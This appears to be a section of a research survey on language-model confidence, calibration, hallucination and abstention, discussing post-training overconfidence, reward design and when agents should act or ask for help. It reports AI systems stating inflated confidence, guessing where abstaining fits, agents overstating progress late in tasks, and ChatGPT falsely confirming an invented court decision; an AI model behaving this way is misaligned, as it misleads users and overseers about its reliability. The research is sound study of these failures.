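SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, applies the same idea to longer passages. It compares each sentence of a passage with other passages the model wrote for the same prompt. If a passage gives a date of birth and the others give different ones, the model probably invented it.

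Farquhar and colleagues aimed their method at what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary. The method can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. If all ten sampled answers are Rome, the entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a study led from MIT, try to catch such mistakes by asking other models too. They add two quantities:

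total uncertainty = disagreement within the model + extra disagreement with other models.

Suppose a model always answers Rome, so the first quantity is 0. Of four other models, one answers Rome and three answer Paris. If similarity is 1 for two answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the average similarity between the first model's answers and the others' is 0.25. Total uncertainty is then 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, all of it from the second quantity. The method uses models from different companies, which are less likely to share mistakes than copies of one model.

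The researchers took two answers from each of five small models, the same total as asking one model ten times. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the AUROC rose by 0.15 on average. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 with GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method works less well when a question has many good answers, because models can then disagree without any of them being wrong. It also fails if all the models learned the same mistake from similar training data.

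### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are usually well calibrated when confidence is the share of sampled answers that have the most common meaning. This holds even though developers train base models to predict the next token, without scoring whether an answer is true.

Their explanation is that miscalibration would leave an easy improvement unused. Imagine a model that gives its favoured answer 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the 70% to 60%, and raising the alternatives in proportion, would reduce the training loss. If we count only whether the favoured answer is right, the average loss falls from 0.696 to 0.673. Since training searches for ways to lower the loss, it should find this one. The full argument has three steps:

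1. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this.
2. Training a base model finds the improvements that are easy for the model to learn. This is an assumption, though Nakkiran and others had earlier proved a weaker, related result.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will divide by meaning. This is a conjecture. The researchers prove only that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if the model's confidence at each point in the answer were available. That does not show that training would find it.

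They tested the prediction in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured token probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

The theory also suggests why image classifiers are less consistent. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of classifiers often keep training as long as the error rate falls, even if the loss on new images is rising.

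### What post-training does

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provided a prominent early sign that post-training harms calibration. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4's ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. Post-training made the models more accurate, but in normal chat use their ECE was 15.8 percentage points higher on average. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, it rose from 4.0% to 13.7%. Most of the average increase, 13.1 points, remained when the post-trained models got the same plain prompt as the base models. The rest came from the chat format, which divides the text into user and assistant turns.

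They also put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the post-trained model how likely it was to be right. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 8 to 22 points. A user can therefore get a more cautious estimate by presenting the model's answer as their own and asking how likely it is to be right. Some overconfidence remains even then, because the six open models' confidences in a question's four options added up to at least 135% on average, although only one option could be right.

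One proposed cause of poor calibration is the training objective. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument for expecting good calibration applies only when training uses a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. Training on example answers normally uses such a loss, but training on human preferences or rewards does not. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training.

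Preferences can also favour confidence directly. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are right.

Rewards for correctness alone can have a similar effect. Suppose the information available to a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. If the model gives A in 60% of its attempts and B in the rest, it earns the reward 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always gives A. Training therefore pushes it towards always giving A, and agreement among its samples rises to 100% even though A still has a 60% chance of being right.

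Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with this kind of reward. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy improved, but its calibration error, counting only overconfident answers, grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

Such training can also damage discrimination. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that as accuracy improved, the model's probabilities became worse at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. They suggest that training makes both kinds of answer more probable.

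Loss of discrimination is harder to repair than a general excess of confidence. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely restored the calibration of an early model trained on human preferences. But, as with classifiers, rescaling does little to improve discrimination. This is one reason some researchers now include calibration in the reward.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

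Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning destroys calibration, whereas Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary chat models on LifeEval, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different signals on different tasks.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence as the agreement among 50 sampled answers, and found that reasoning before answering harmed calibration on mathematics problems. Their theory requires that a model can predict its final answer before it starts working, which it usually can't do on a hard problem. Base models that reasoned were underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer on nearly every question and the others scatter, confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is right close to 100%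 of the time. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on school mathematics, but they were overconfident on competition problems.

Michael and colleagues measured stated confidence on a task where the model can work out the probability, for instance from what it has learned about lifespans. The two groups of models guessed ages about equally well, scoring 54.2% and 52.8%, so the difference in ECE came mainly from their stated confidence, which correlated with the real probability at 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. But the study does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the researchers also told the chat models to reason step by step. The groups also differed in size and training.

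If a model has already written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the token "C" becomes highly probable in the final line, even if the reasoning was wrong. Michael and colleagues give this as a reason not to treat that probability as a measure of confidence.

### Signals inside the network

A model may also contain information about its own knowledge that its answers do not show. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for this information in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built an approximate copy of the network from features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested their findings by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

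"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes "can't answer" the default response to questions about people and things. Features that respond to familiar names switch off this default. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates these features, so the model answers, while an unknown name leaves the default in place.

This mechanism can also produce hallucinations. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to switch off the default even when the model lacks the fact the user wants. The model then answers, possibly with a guess.

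The evidence comes from selected cases in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. By changing these features, researchers made the chat version refuse questions about well-known subjects or invent facts about unknown ones. They had found the features in the base model, which suggests that post-training reused an existing mechanism.

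## Deciding when a model should answer, abstain or ask for help

A confidence score is useful when it affects whether a model answers, abstains (for example by saying "I don't know") or passes the question to someone else. The best choice depends on the model's confidence and on how serious a mistake would be.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, for some t between 0 and 1. If a model answers with confidence p, its expected score is

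p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when the model's confidence, p, is greater than t, so the model should answer only above that threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering at 0.6 confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 0.9 confidence the expected score is 0.6, so it should answer. If wrong answers lose no points, t is zero and even a wild guess has a positive expected score.

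Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose writing this rule into the instructions of tests for language models. (Their preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2 instead of 3.) The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), points out that the right penalty depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

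The rule fails if the confidence is badly calibrated. The system in the first section's worked example gave 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 45 were right. At t = 0.8, a mistake costs 4 points. If 90% of the answers had been right, the system would have scored 54 − 6 × 4 = 30. It scored 45 − 15 × 4 = −15, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by abstaining on all 60.

### Why base models make up facts

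Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations begin when the base model is trained and persist because most tests reward guessing. Their argument about how hallucinations begin extends a 2024 proof by Kalai and Vempala, and concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a person's birthday was not in the training data, a model can only guess it.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of examples in a sample that appear exactly once to estimate the chance that the next example will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. A base model imitates its training text, and people who write about a birthday usually give a date. The model therefore gives dates for unfamiliar people too, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

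The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 0.20, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least 0.18. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9, so the bound is negative and doesn't limit the error rate.

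The bound is also uninformative about facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. Most publications are mentioned in several places, so the bound does not explain why models so often invent references to books and articles. The *Nature* paper suggests that they may do so because neural networks store such details less reliably than a database would.

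This theorem uses a weaker definition of calibration than the usual one, which compares confidence with accuracy at every level of confidence. The theorem's δ uses a single cut-off and compares how often the model's own output has a probability above it with how often real training text does. A model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero, even though it has learned nothing. Because the theorem assumes less about calibration, it applies to more models.

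A model that abstains can avoid the errors that the bound otherwise implies. If it answers "I don't know" to every question about an unfamiliar birthday, it makes no mistakes on them, but its output no longer resembles the training text, so δ is large. It can still be well calibrated in the usual sense, since its confidence in the answers it does give may match their accuracy. The claim in the title of Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* therefore holds only for models that reproduce how often people state such facts.

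### Why the guessing continues

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks discourage abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

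OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the preprint, illustrates the problem with two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last column deducts 1 point for each mistake.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of the newer model, even though o4-mini makes almost three times as many mistakes. Its lead may come entirely from guessing. When the researchers repeated the comparison for the *Nature* paper, o4-mini was again more accurate, at 20.6% to 16.0%. But when they told both models always to give their best guess, the newer model was right 21.8% of the time and o4-mini 20.2%.

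They also tested whether stating the penalty would change which methods look worthwhile. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models and added a simple check in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The table shows the average score per question.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated | Penalty of 1, stated, with check |
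|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced mistakes, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. With a stated penalty, the check improved every score. Just telling the models about the penalty also helped, and it helped Grok 4 the most.

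One objection is that users may prefer a confident answer to "I don't know", and they rarely tell a model how much harm a mistake would do. The *Nature* paper accepts that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use. It suggests that such tests could apply penalties suited to each question, to measure whether a model can judge how serious a mistake would be. Developers can also choose a different threshold for each product, since someone who likes quick guesses in a quiz may not want them about medicines.

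Another objection is that better grading may not be enough, and the experiment supports it. When a mistake lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. They were given the rule and abstained more as the penalty rose, but they were too overconfident to apply it well. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers will not adopt methods that reduce mistakes as long as those methods lower the scores people watch. The experiment shows how the incentive works, but not how developers would respond if it changed.

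### How well models abstain

Some newer benchmarks penalise mistakes. AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. At launch, only three of the models tested scored above zero.

Models differ greatly in how readily they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were asked about invented species of microbes and explicitly allowed to answer "NA". The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B. The small gpt-5-nano did slightly better than the full GPT-5, which fits OpenAI's argument that a model need not be large to recognize its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can decline any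 question in the language, whereas one with some ability has to judge whether it can answer correctly. But Llama-3.2-3B is small too, so training must also matter. Spotting an invented name is also probably easier than noticing a gap in knowledge of a real subject.

Training models to reason often made them worse at abstaining on AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of questions that models should decline to answer. This would be expected if the training rewards only correct answers, because abstaining then gets no more reward than a wrong answer.

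### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward itself. Their models give an answer and a confidence q, and receive

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, stating a confidence of 1 earns 0.2 on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1). Stating 0.6 earns 0.36, which is the most the model can get for that answer.

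The reward also encourages accuracy. When the stated confidence equals the true chance p, the expected reward is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone would not do this, because a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic loss can again make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero.

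Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, some of which lacked the documents needed to answer them. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a version rewarded only for correctness, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, its ECE averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-only version and 0.40 for the base model. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the correctness-only version to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

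An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) suggests why it is hard to reduce. The same method, applied to a Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, lowered ECE on other subjects from 0.50 to 0.20, but the AUROC was only 0.54, barely better than chance. The model had become less confident overall, but its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on mathematics was also two points lower than with a reward for correctness alone, and a Llama model lost more than seven points. Lee and Lee's own method, which also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning, recovered much of the lost accuracy and reduced Qwen's ECE on other subjects to 0.16, but the AUROC stayed at 0.54.

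*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how models state confidence before this training begins. The three models examined nearly always stated one of a few high numbers, and fewer than 5% of their answers had a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only outputs the model produces, so a model that hardly ever states 0.3 has little chance to learn when 0.3 would be right. After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues trained the model before reinforcement learning on examples with confidences spread evenly over the whole range, which improved both calibration and discrimination with all five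 reward methods they tried.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with this probability (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier done something similar with P(IK).

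But the trained confidence depended on two different signals. On questions close to the training data, it followed accuracy. Further away, it followed the consistency of the model's answers, which Yax and colleagues define as

consistency = 1 − H/log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the M options. If a model gives a wrong option 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, its accuracy on the question is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. A confidence that follows consistency will be high for this answer, although the answer is almost certain to be wrong.

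For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence on new arithmetic questions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The difficulty of these questions fell between levels in the training data, so the model had practised on very similar ones. On medical topics absent from the training data, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The medical model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, even on the many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option.

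On unfamiliar questions, therefore, neither calibration training nor repeated sampling seems to detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Yax and colleagues suggest that such mistakes may be undetectable from inside the model, because a firmly held false belief can look the same as a true one. Their models were small and answered without reasoning, so larger models may do better. Until someone shows that they do, an operator has reason to test a trained model's confidence on the questions that matter and to use an outside check, such as a search or a different model, for high-stakes decisions.

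### Deciding whether to act

A model acting as an agent has to judge whether it will succeed before it has a result. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three companies to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks. All were overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except among the Claude models.

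The researchers then offered the models nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and each model could solve about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. The models' choices mostly made sense given the chances of success they stated, so their losses came from misjudging those chances. Sonnet improved mainly by becoming more cautious, since it got no better at telling which tasks it could do.

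In a study of longer tasks, ten models worked on 499 real software faults, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and estimated their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they would complete, then rose slowly on those they would fail, so the AUROC improved at first and later fell below its starting value. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and the reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may behave differently. Still, an agent's report late in a task that it is nearly finished is weak evidence of success, and testing its work is safer.

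Better self-knowledge also has a downside for safety. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection whenever an action fails, so an agent that can predict its failures is more dangerous.

An agent that can ask for help needs a different threshold. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure costs L, and asking a person always leads to success but costs h in time and attention. Acting alone is better only if

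(1 − p) × (1 + L) < h.

With L = 3 and h = 0.2, the agent should act alone only when its confidence is above 95%, compared with 75% when its only alternative was giving up. The smaller the penalty for asking (h), the more often the agent should ask. If that penalty is larger than the value of a success, the agent should choose between acting and giving up.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a robot system that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask a person for help. A language model proposes several possible next actions, and conformal prediction narrows them down. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. For example, if a person tells the robot to put a bowl in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the table, the robot may keep both options and ask which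 bowl the person means. The method guarantees a chosen rate of success on average if new tasks resemble those used to fit it and the person answers correctly. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) builds on KnowNo by giving the model worked examples of reasoning about similar instructions, so that the robot asks fewer unnecessary questions.

When a reinforcement learning agent can neither ask for help nor experiment, a common approach is pessimism, in which the agent assigns a lower value to actions that its training data cover poorly and so prefers familiar ones.

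### How people respond to confidence

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead its users if its wording does not convey its confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations increased their trust even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, for example by adding "I am not sure" to low-confidence answers, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

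Such wording works only if people pay attention to it. The *Nature* paper argues that in many applications, withholding a doubtful answer may be better than attaching a warning that some users will ignore. This is also why the paper does not accept calibration error as a measure of hallucination, since a perfectly calibrated model can still make many false statements.

Asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer offers little protection. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in New York, a lawyer submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered yes. In June 2023 the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases in which someone had relied on material invented by AI.
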